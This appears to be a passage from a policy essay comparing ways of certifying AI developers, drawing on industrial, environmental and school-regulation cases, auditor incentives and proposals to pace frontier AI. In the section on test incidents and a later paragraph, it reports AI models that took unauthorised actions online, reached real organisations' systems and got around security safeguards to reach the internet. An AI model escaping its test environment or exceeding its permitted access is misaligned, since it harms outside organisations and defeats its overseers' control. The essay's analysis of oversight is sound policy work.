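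This rule is awkward because a certifier that doesn't look hard will seldom find evidence that obliges it to look harder. The French court avoided the problem by holding that TÜV's auditors already had the evidence in the purchasing figures. TÜV objected that spotting the shortfall would have meant picking out one gel among many raw materials, allowing for existing stocks and comparing the result with production at every audit. That objection is reasonable when purchases are a little low, but there was a year with none at all. The court upheld the finding that TÜV had breached its duty, but sent part of the case back because the lower court had blamed TÜV for implants sold from April 2001, before the fraud began.

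A second ruling on the same day, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), describes how the auditors recorded serious and repeated departures from the approved quality system, including in sterilisation and complaint handling. They then played down these departures and recommended that PIP keep its certificate, while the TÜV subsidiary that employed them grew closer to PIP over the years. A trajectory certificate would make such leniency easier to excuse, because an auditor could describe each unsolved problem as one the company was working on.

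French courts repeated the point about inspections in two further rulings in 2024 on a certifier's liability for failing to make the visits that could have revealed the defect (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025, in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*).

### The Ali Enterprises fire

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi killed nearly 300 workers, many of them behind locked exits (Walsh and Greenhouse, 2012, *Factory cleared for safety before deaths*).

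Three weeks earlier, the Italian certification company RINA had certified the factory to SA8000, an international standard for working conditions. The certificate was supposed to mean that the factory was safe and healthy to work in, so it certified the current level of safety rather than improvement. Certifying a level therefore doesn't protect people if the auditor gets the level wrong.

The factory may have looked different during audits than on ordinary working days. The Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights group, reports that a RINA subcontractor carried out the audit, and quotes a worker who said that the factory put up fire extinguishers only when auditors came. This is one man's account, though PIP's staff prepared for audits in a similar way. Zaheer (2012), in *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster*, describes SA8000 certification as following an audit of policies,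 procedures and documents. Paperwork would not have shown whether the doors opened, but somebody who arrived unannounced during a shift and tried every exit would have found out within an hour.

A Karachi court later convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately, but the locked exits would have been just as deadly in an accidental one. A factory can keep its exits locked for years without losing a worker to fire, because no fire breaks out. If its managers also bought some extinguishers during that time, the factory would even appear to be improving.

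The body that accredits SA8000 certifiers opened an investigation immediately, according to a statement in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Q & A*.

### Performance Track

Performance Track, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran from 2000 to 2009, is the closest of these cases to a trajectory certificate. A facility could join if it had an environmental management system, kept the public informed, had a record of complying with the law and was committed to continuous improvement. It published three-year commitments to improve in two to four areas of its choice. In return, it received public recognition and some lighter regulation, including a low priority for routine inspections.

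The EPA's Office of Inspector General, which audits the agency independently, checked a random sample of 30 Performance Track members. *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value* (2007) reports that only 2 of them had met all their commitments, which implies that the share among all members was very probably below a quarter.

Most members that missed a target still made progress. Most members also had better records on compliance and toxic releases than the average for their industry, but some had worse records than their peers and carried the same badge. The programme's staff used the four entry conditions as their definition of environmental leadership, and none of the four compared a facility's pollution with that of other facilities. A plant that released three times as much toxic waste as its industry's average could promise a 10% cut, keep its promise,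 and still release 2.7 times the average while being recognised as a leader.

Such plants were not difficult to find, because the EPA already held most of the data that the inspector general used to compare members with their industries. The inspector general recommended that the agency add this comparison to the entry conditions. The EPA accepted all the recommendations, although it disagreed with the inspector general about how to judge the programme and how far it had succeeded.

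The most worrying part of the design was the low priority members got for inspections. The EPA offered it so that inspectors could spend their time on riskier sites. That makes sense if the members are safer, but it also made unsafe members less likely to be discovered. A regulator that inspected certified AI developers less often would run the same risk, and the harm could be much greater.

### AI models that got out during tests

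The AI incidents that companies disclosed between July and September 2026 did far less harm than the disasters above, but the certificates and published goals of the time gave no warning of them.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had got into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to attack practice targets. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had accessed the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing.

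Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a separate case from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident of its own, from January, which its first search had missed. It came across the missing records while preparing material for METR.

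Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would normally still have been in force. If its undisclosed scope included these tests, the certificate meant that Anthropic had procedures for testing its models and dealing with suppliers, but not that any given test environment was sealed. Anthropic's Roadmap had no goal of keeping models under test out of other people's systems. The closest goal, on monitoring AI development, was not yet due. A product certificate would not have applied either, because the testers had deliberately switched off the safeguards against hacking.

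None of these assurances specifically covered the failure. Anthropic had not promised that they would, but a reader who relied on the certificate and the goals in June 2026 would have had no reason to expect the failure. An auditor who asked that month how many models had broken out of tests would probably have been told none, although the first known case had happened five months earlier.

An auditor would have had trouble finding the three incidents disclosed in July by sampling. If each incident took up one of the 141,000 records, an auditor who read 1,000 at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding any of them. A 95% chance would have required reading about 89,000. Trying to connect to the internet from inside the test environment before the tests began would have been much easier. That would have caught the misconfiguration, though not the British case, in which the access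 was intentional.

Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. At that rate, a developer that ran a million tests a year could expect about 21 break-ins a year. If it halved the rate but ran five times as many tests, it could expect about 53.

### What the cases leave out

All these cases except Performance Track are well known because something went badly wrong, which makes certificates look worse than they are. Suppose 2% of factories would have a fatal fire within ten years without certification, and certification cuts this to 1%. Among 1,000 certified factories, ten would have fatal fires and certification would prevent fires at ten others. Journalists could accurately report that certification failed at the first ten, but there would be no fires to report at the other ten.

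Cases can therefore show that a certificate or an improving record can hide a serious danger, and how it happened, but they can't show how often it happens. The studies of certified firms described earlier are better evidence of frequency, and some of them found reductions in harm. The inspector general's random sample is also useful because it included the members that were doing well.

The cases also make the warning signs look more reliable than they were. The Baker Panel found significant weaknesses at all five BP refineries, but only Texas City had suffered a disaster on that scale. Another of the five, at Toledo in Ohio, had a fatal fire in 2022, under joint ownership. *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2025) links the two accidents. An auditor who had refused to certify any of the five in 2004 would have looked overcautious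 about most of them for years afterwards. The refusals could still have been right, because a refinery can be unacceptably dangerous even if it never explodes.

Hindsight also makes the missed checks look easier. Investigators at Texas City knew which tower to examine, whereas an auditor the year before would have had to decide where to look in a whole refinery. But an auditor can visit unannounced without knowing where the problem is, and at least in the PIP case, the court was sure that an unannounced visit would have been enough.

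## How rewarding improvement changes behaviour

PIP's staff hid the industrial gel only when they knew an audit was coming. People adapt their behaviour to whatever others check. The fifth premise, that rewarding improvement changes the behaviour of more developers than a pass mark does, depends on this tendency.

### Three developers and one certificate

Suppose three more invented developers, D, E and F, pose yearly catastrophe risks of 8%, 1.6% and 0.8%. Each can halve its risk this year for $40 million, and halve it again for another $40 million. A certificate would bring in $100 million of extra sales.

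If the certifier requires a risk of 1% or less, only E has a reason to reduce its risk. F already passes, and D would have to halve its risk three times, at a cost of $120 million, to win a certificate worth $100 million. If the certifier instead rewards any developer that halves its risk, all three will do so.

| Developer | Risk now | After a 1% pass mark | After a reward for halving |
|---|---|---|---|
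| D | 8% | 8% | 4% |
| E | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| F | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Expected catastrophes per century, all three | 10.4 | 9.6 | 5.2 |

On these figures the reward for improvement does far more good, mainly because it leads D, the most dangerous of the three, to improve. But D, at 4%, now holds the same certificate as F, at 0.4%. The comparison also assumes that D may operate without a certificate. If the law required one, D would have to complete all three halvings or stop, and the bottom row of the table would be 2.6 or 1.6, well below 5.2. So the fifth premise is plausible for a voluntary certificate but fails for an enforced licence.

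A rule based on current risk level doesn't need a single pass mark either. If developers were charged $110 million a year for each percentage point of risk, D would save $440 million a year by halving its risk, and even F would save $44 million. All three would act, and nobody would have to agree on a baseline. The regulator would need a figure for each developer's risk, but in practice a certifier who pays for halving would need one too.

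### The ratchet effect

The example covers only one year. If the certifier then measures further improvement from the new, lower figure, a developer that did well has made its next certificate harder to get. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled an enterprise whose planners base future targets partly on current performance. The enterprise has to weigh the reward for a better result now against a harder target later.

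Suppose D has two safeguards ready to install, each of which would halve its risk. Each year, the certifier awards a certificate, again worth $100 million, to any developer that has halved its risk from the year before.

| D's choice | Risk in year 1 | Risk in year 2 | Certificates | Chance of a catastrophe over both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install both now | 2% | 2% | 1 | 4.0% |
| Install one now and one next year | 4% | 2% | 2 | 5.9% |

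If D delays a safeguard it could install today, it earns another $100 million and raises the chance of a catastrophe by almost two percentage points. Its record also looks better, because it shows two years of steady halving instead of one excellent year and one flat one.

The effect is weaker if the target moves only part of the way, but it can still be large. Take work that needs fresh effort every year, such as searching for faults. A developer earns a bonus for each unit by which its result beats the target, and every year the target moves a fraction λ of the way towards the latest result. One extra unit this year earns one unit of bonus now. It then costs λ next year, λ(1 − λ) the year after and so on, as the target drifts back down. If the developer discounts future money at a rate r a year, the extra unit is worth only

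r / (r + λ)

of the bonus on offer. With λ at one half and r at 10%, this is one sixth. A certifier who offers $6 million for some extra testing has given the developer a reason to spend only $1 million on it.

A certifier can avoid the problem by fixing several years of targets in advance. If D had to reach 4% this year and 2% next year, it could install both safeguards at once without losing its certificate. But the certifier has to stick to those targets even when D does unexpectedly well. That is difficult in a field where models, tests and even threshold definitions change every few months.

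It is less clear how much the ratchet effect matters in practice. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) ran an experiment in which firms could respond to higher output by demanding more or paying less. They found substantial ratchet effects, which nearly vanished when they introduced labour market competition. *The Ratchet Effect*, a study of managers and executives based on nine annual surveys, found that companies did raise targets after good results. However, managers who had done well tended to find their next targets easier, especially where long-term commitments were more credible. Anthropic finished its red-teaming goal almost three months early. A company worried about a tougher goal next time might have avoided finishing early.

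Competition among certifiers would end the ratchet effect, but it would also remove much of the certificate's value, so it is a doubtful remedy. A developer could leave a certifier who keeps raising the target, just as a worker can leave an employer who keeps raising the quota. Certifiers who wanted to keep their clients would learn not to raise targets.

### Low baselines, easy goals and uncounted work

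A developer can also raise its starting figure by delaying a safeguard. Suppose a safeguard that would cut D's risk from 8% to 4% is ready in December, just before the certifier's first assessment in January. If D installs it at once, the certifier records 4% and sees no improvement. If D waits until February, the certifier records 8% at first and later finds that the risk has halved, but the two-month delay adds about 0.7 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe.

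D may not even have to delay anything. It could estimate its risk pessimistically in the first assessment and more optimistically in the second. An auditor would struggle to object to the first estimate, because a pessimistic self-assessment looks candid.

Goals have a similar weakness, because a developer knows better than any certifier which ones it can easily meet. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) starts from a similar observation, that a firm generally knows more than the planner about what it can produce. Suppose a developer can attempt one project with a 50% chance of cutting its risk by four percentage points, or another with a 95% chance of cutting it by one. The first is worth about twice as much on average, but a certifier who counts completed goals will favour the second. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic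 describes its Roadmap goals as "ambitious but achievable". Outsiders can see which goals it met but can't tell how hard they were.

Developers may also neglect whatever the certifier doesn't count. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses workers who are paid per item and so have little reason to look after their machines. It also mentions a South Carolina teacher who gave students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. One remedy it suggests is to divide the work, so that the person who maintains the machine doesn't earn more by running it harder.

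A developer could similarly give the search for unknown dangers to a team whose pay doesn't depend on the certified indicator. Developer C would need this most. Its largest risk is its model's wrong aims, which its tests can't detect, so a reward for reducing measurable failures would give it a reason to move researchers away from that risk.

### Thresholds that companies would rather not declare

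Rules based on a developer's current safety level also distort behaviour. Under Anthropic's original scaling policy, declaring that a model had crossed a capability threshold could have forced the company to add very costly safeguards or pause. This gave Anthropic a reason not to declare it, which Williams and Freund list among the company's justifications for rewriting the policy in 2026. Karnofsky has described strong pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls.

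The old policy's escape clause could have biased the company's judgement in another way. Williams and Freund point out that a company relying on it would be tempted to argue that its marginal risk was small, even when it wasn't.

Declaring a threshold met is less of a burden for Anthropic under the new policy, and within nine months of the rewrite it declared that the threshold for automated research had been met. This fits the theory, but it is a single case, and the models had also become much more capable. The old policy's incentive to avoid such declarations was not overwhelming, since Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 safeguards under it, though these were safeguards it was able to implement.

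A trajectory rule would shift this incentive without removing it. Suppose a certifier pays $25 million for each percentage point by which a developer's risk falls from one year to the next. A developer at 4% that reports 3% gains $25 million this year, but loses the same amount next year unless it keeps up the false figure. A one-off lie is therefore less profitable than under a pass mark, where it could win a whole certificate. But the developer also has a reason to exaggerate its risk at the start, which a pass mark doesn't give it.

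Anthropic's rewrite made it easier to be honest by reducing the consequences of a declaration. A regulator could do the same with any rule, but this would weaken the rule. It could instead keep the consequences and have an outside auditor do the measuring, but then the auditor's own incentives would matter.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some unusually good evidence about auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, industrial plants there that were likely to pollute heavily had to submit a yearly environmental audit from a firm they chose and paid. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that typically cost about 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that many auditors were skipping measurements.

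Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat and moved about half of them, chosen at random, to the new system for two years. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
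- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees and the most accurate half 52,500.

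Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. Back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but only 19% were actually in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

The new system cut these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring better auditors. But auditors under the new system still reported 39% of plants as just below the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

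The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the researchers' own network. The fall came from the dirtiest plants and was mostly in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit rose from 57% by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance.

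The penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator ordered or threatened closure, or cut off a plant's utilities, in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% where it was more than ten times. The dirtiest plants therefore had the most to fear from an honest report. Because penalties grew with pollution, these plants improved even though nobody was rewarding improvement. But many plants stayed above the limit, so a certificate for improvement could have gone to a plant that was still breaking the law.

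The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each one mattered, though reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues also warn that back-checkers might collude with auditors over a longer period. Gujarat's government was convinced enough to extend random assignment across the state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, and plants pay a fixed fee.

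### Who chooses and pays AI auditors

Under the White House accord, each developer hires its own external auditor, as Gujarat's plants once did. AI auditors have more reason to be careful, since their clients are famous and a scandal could ruin an auditor. But leniency is also easier to hide in AI, because an auditor who calls a risk "low" can always defend the rating as a matter of judgement, whereas a particulate reading is either right or wrong. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

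Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships, and that people moving between industry and auditing, in either direction, wait out a cooling-off period. They also propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Finally, they call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Changing how auditors are paid is the closest of these measures to the Gujarat reform, and probably the most important. Disclosure alone would have achieved little in Gujarat, because everyone already knew who paid the auditors.

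It is less obvious who should pay instead. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small and could easily come to depend on the AI companies they evaluate. Charitable funding also raises suspicion. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much work on AI risk. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has called on developers to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators, but Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of its members share donors and staff with one another and with the industry.

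The Forum has published an independence standard, AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Stricter rules could close most of these gaps.

The same article raises a harder problem, that developers control future access. An evaluator who hopes to test next year's model may soften this year's report even if a charity pays for the evaluation. Anthropic has voluntarily given METR "employee-like access", but Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight. Gujarat's plants could not refuse the auditor assigned to them. A central fund for AI audits would need a similar right of entry for its auditors, or developers would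 still be choosing who audits them.

With that right, a regulator could copy much of the Gujarat scheme. Few teams are qualified, but even random assignment among three or four would stop a developer from replacing an auditor over a bad report. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need a long time to learn a client's business, as they surely would here. Desai asks who audits the AI auditors. In Gujarat, engineering colleges checked the auditors' work, and a second team of AI evaluators could likewise rerun a random sample of the first team's tests on the same version of the model.

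Paying for accuracy is harder, because nobody can back-check a judgement that catastrophic risk is low. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical scheme that might help, in which an employer randomly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports the change. A regulator could hide models with known flaws among those that auditors examine, and pay the auditors according to how many of those flaws they find.

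## Combining a minimum level with a duty to improve

Rewarding improvement might persuade a very dangerous developer to halve its risk, but it could then display the same certificate as a developer that is ten times safer. One remedy is to require developers to meet a minimum safety level first and then to improve on it. British safety regulators have done roughly this since the late 1980s.

### Britain's three regions of risk

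Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), first explained which risks it would tolerate when it published a document about nuclear power stations. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* later extended the approach to other hazards. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites where a major chemical accident could happen, divides risks into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable, and those in the bottom region are broadly acceptable. A risk in between is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

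The consultancy Risktec lists the figures that hazardous industries generally use. They refer to one person's chance of being killed in a year.

| Region | Workers | Members of the public | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Tolerable if ALARP | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10,000 | Keep reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
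| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 1 million | Keep it there |

HSE chose the upper limit for workers because some high-risk groups already faced about that much risk, so the limit partly reflects what people had tolerated.

Under British case law, an operator has to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. If a measure would prevent £1 million of harm, the operator couldn't refuse it just because it cost £1.2 million, but could probably refuse it if it cost £50 million.

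Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable even if it is falling. If a factory owner halves workers' yearly risk from 1 in 250 to 1 in 500, for example, it is still too high. When the risk is below the limit, the owner has to keep looking for reasonable ways to reduce it.

In the middle region, the operator's duty depends on what it could still reasonably do, not on last year's figure. A company that installs a safeguard early therefore doesn't face a harder target than a rival that delays, which avoids much of the ratchet effect. A company with nothing reasonable left to do doesn't have to improve until someone invents a better safeguard or makes an existing one cheaper.

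HSE has said that it does not apply precisely the same limits to every industry, and Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, criticise how companies use them. One easy mistake is to compare the risk from each possible accident with the limit separately. Ten possible accidents that each have a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing a neighbour would all pass, but the neighbour's combined risk would be 1 in 2,000, five times the limit.

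These limits are for one person's risk, and a disaster that kills many people at once needs its own limit. HSE suggests a 1 in 5,000 (0.02%) chance a year of an accident that kills 50 or more. Developer A's 10% risk is 500 times that limit. Developer B looks safe mainly by comparison with A, and its 0.1% risk is still five times the limit. If B's catastrophe would kill everybody, B would also break the individual limit, because each member of the public would face a 1 in 1,000 chance of death every year.

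### The safe harbor rule in American schools

The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 let schools improve instead of reaching the required level. It judged American schools by whether they made "adequate yearly progress", which depended mainly on pupils' scores in state tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Adequate Yearly Progress (AYP)*. Each state set a target for the share of pupils who had to be proficient. *Fifty Ways to Leave a Child Behind* (Davidson, Reback and colleagues, 2013) describes how states based their first targets on 2002 scores and then raised them towards 100% by 2014.

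A school that missed its target could still pass under a rule called "safe harbor". The version for federally run Native American schools, in the *Code of Federal Regulations*, sets two conditions for each group of pupils that missed the target. The share of the group below proficient must fall by at least 10% from the year before, and the group must make progress on another academic measure.

The 10% is a proportion of the failing share. A school with 60% of its pupils failing had to get down to 54%, then 48.6%, and so on. After twelve such years, the share is

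60% × 0.9^12 ≈ 17%.

So a school could pass every year from 2002 to 2014 and still have one pupil in six failing at the end, when the law's target was zero. Repeated 10% cuts would never reach zero, however many years the school had. Education Week (2008) described a calculation in which a Philadelphia school would pass in 2014 with only 61% of its pupils proficient.

As Education Week pointed out, a school where 90% of pupils were failing would find safe harbor's 10% cut extremely difficult, since it would have to bring nine pupils in every hundred up to standard in a single year. A small group, though, could meet the target by luck. If 18 of 30 pupils failed one year and 16 the next, the number failing had fallen by 11%, which was enough.

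Because each year was compared with the one before, a school could also pass the 10% test without lasting improvement. If its share of failing students went from 60% to 54%, back to 60% and down to 54% again, it would pass every second year. The law imposed sanctions only after two consecutive years of failure, so the school could avoid them indefinitely.

The rule was reasonable for schools. Closing a struggling school doesn't improve its pupils' reading, and the pupils who reach the standard benefit even if others don't. But postponing a dangerous AI model doesn't harm anyone as directly, and a 10% smaller chance of a catastrophe doesn't reduce the harm if the catastrophe happens.

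### At least as good as the existing system

French railways have a rule called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good". A new transport system must pose no more risk overall than a comparable existing one. Engineers only have to agree on which system to use for comparison, not on an acceptable number of deaths.

This works well for railways because existing lines have long accident records and passengers broadly accept their level of safety. But GAMAB sets no absolute limit on risk, so how strict it is depends on how safe the older system was. A's next model would pass with a 5% risk because the last one posed 10%. B's next model would fail with a 0.11% risk because that is slightly higher than its predecessor's, even though A's model would be about 45 times riskier.

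The word "overall" also allows trade-offs. A new metro line may have more accidents at the platform edge if a large enough drop in collisions makes up for them. That is reasonable when the accidents are of similar kinds and engineers can count them. An AI developer could use the same reasoning to argue that better filters against weapons requests offset a greater risk of losing control of its model, but no one could check whether they did.

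GAMAB is still useful alongside a limit, because it would stop a safe developer from becoming less safe. The European Code of Practice uses comparison this way, since it accepts a reference model only if that model's own risks were acceptable.

### Proposed risk limits for AI

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers whether AI companies should adopt numerical limits on risk like those in aviation and nuclear power. In American aviation, for instance, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour.

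Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is an amount of computing power used in training. It is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of danger, so they would use it only to pick out models that need a closer look. Capability thresholds, which most developers already publish, are a better guide. A risk threshold sets how likely a given harm is allowed to be. That likelihood is what people care about, but a risk threshold is the hardest of the three to check.

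Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in risk thresholds. A company that sets its limit beforehand can't as easily persuade itself later that its current risk is acceptable. It also has to act on its risk estimates, and it can switch to better safeguards without changing the limit. But estimates of AI risk are very unreliable, and a strict limit gives companies a reason to produce low ones. Somebody also has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and what to do about uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to set the limits.

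The proposed solution is to use the risk limit indirectly. A company or regulator chooses an acceptable level of risk, estimates which capabilities would push risk above that level and which safeguards would bring it back down, and then makes most decisions by checking capabilities and safeguards.

Suppose that ten groups a year would try to make a biological weapon with a model's help, and that each would have a 1% chance of succeeding if the model answered freely. The chance of an attack would then be about 10% a year. If the limit is 0.1%, the safeguards have to stop 99% of the attempts, and an auditor can test whether they do. But if the estimate of ten groups is wrong and a hundred would try, the same safeguards leave the public with a risk of about 1%, ten times the limit.

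For this reason, Koessler and colleagues say risk thresholds should inform decisions rather than determine them. Neither this approach nor the later proposal for common capability thresholds overcomes the objection that nobody can yet verify that a frontier developer is below a numerical limit. Even METR's reviewers could only say that a risk was "low".

### Minimum safeguards that an auditor can observe

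A regulator could instead require a minimum level of safeguards. The developers' own policies already have the right structure. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that they require stronger protection against weight theft and stronger safeguards on a model's use as it approaches dangerous capabilities. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that the law should require frontier developers to test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, show how they have reduced them, publish the results and answer to a government agency. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that developers should secure their whole development environment against outsiders and insiders, and regularly test their own defences.

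British practice offers some support for this approach. According to *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, the three regions apply to risks that can't be quantified as well as to those that can.

Minimum safeguards would have worked fairly well against several of the failures described earlier. If a regulator had required weapons filters to run on every account with access to a model, an auditor could have sent a harmless test request from one account of each type, including a contractor's, and found the gap that Anthropic missed for eleven months. The regulator could also have required developers to check their test environments for internet access. Neither check requires estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

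An auditor who confirms that a safeguard exists hasn't shown that it works. The Ali Enterprises factory had exits, but workers were still trapped inside when it burned. The minimum therefore has to include a result, such as withstanding a fixed amount of effort by a skilled team of attackers, and the regulator has to make the test harder as attackers improve.

The agency must also have the capacity to do the checks. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed American framework, warns that a required check before release would be only as strong as the capacity of CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models. CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The Institute adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

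Developer C is the hardest case because its model may have wrong aims that no test can detect. A regulator can't require a safeguard that nobody has invented, and if it requires only existing ones, C will pass. The minimum for such a model therefore has to be a convincing argument that the danger is absent or contained, and C doesn't have one.

### Slowing capability until safety catches up

If safeguards for the next model don't exist yet, a regulator could delay that model. This is the idea behind two essays by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower growth in capabilities so that risk prevention would have time to keep up. In November, Amodei outlined five principles for federal legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises them as follows:

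- Developers must assess the risks whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government or licensed outside testers must test models, with the power to block both release and internal training.
- Outside evaluators must work inside the companies with employee-like access, much as bank supervisors do.
- Developers must wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
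- Capability thresholds must block the training or deployment of models without matching gains in safety and security.

The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. It is meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI models builds the next without human intervention or understanding. Anthropic's own experimental wait is 14 days, though its staff may use the new model for safety and security work during that time.

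The benefit of waiting depends on how fast safety improves. Suppose each new generation of models takes 120 days to develop and doubles the expected harm, while safety work halves that harm once a year. If capabilities work stops during the wait, the overall risk changes as follows.

| Wait | Generations per year | Risk after a year, compared with now |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 4.1 times |
| 14 days | 2.7 | 3.3 times |
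| 60 days | 2.0 | 2.0 times |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 1.7 times |
| 245 days | 1.0 | No change |

On these assumptions, the proposed wait more than halves the growth in risk over a year, but the risk still rises. The real effect would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep improving capabilities with the previous model. It could be larger if the new model made safety research much faster. The plan therefore needs an agency that can lengthen the wait, and the agency would need some measure of risk to know when to do so.

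The fifth principle comes closer to a minimum level, but much depends on what "matching" means. If a new model could do twice as much harm and the developer halved the chance of failure, its safety gain would match the increase in potential harm, and its risk would stay the same. Developer A could match every gain this way, keep a 10% annual risk of catastrophe, and have a 65% chance of causing one within ten years. Matching gains are enough only for a developer whose risk starts below an acceptable limit.

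Other developers have made similar proposals. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. This rule would set a minimum level, because developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate, not just better than the last ones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet.

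### Objections to Amodei's plan

Some critics think the plan is much too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that after six more generations of Claude, Anthropic could no longer stop its AI from taking control. Six 14-day waits would delay that point by 84 days, and the legal version would delay it by 360 to 540 days. Häggström believes that a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do.

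Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter, so Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, want a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, citing the benefits of AI and the danger of letting authoritarian states build it first. He says, however, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

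Lifland is probably right that waiting a few months would not be enough if safety research takes years. But nobody knows how long it will take, which is another reason to tie permission to evidence of safety instead of a number of days.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, makes the opposite objection. VandeHei and Allen quote his charge of "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies are asking for rules with fixed costs that they can afford and start-ups can't. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks had argued in September that product liability, rather than an approval regime, should discipline AI companies.

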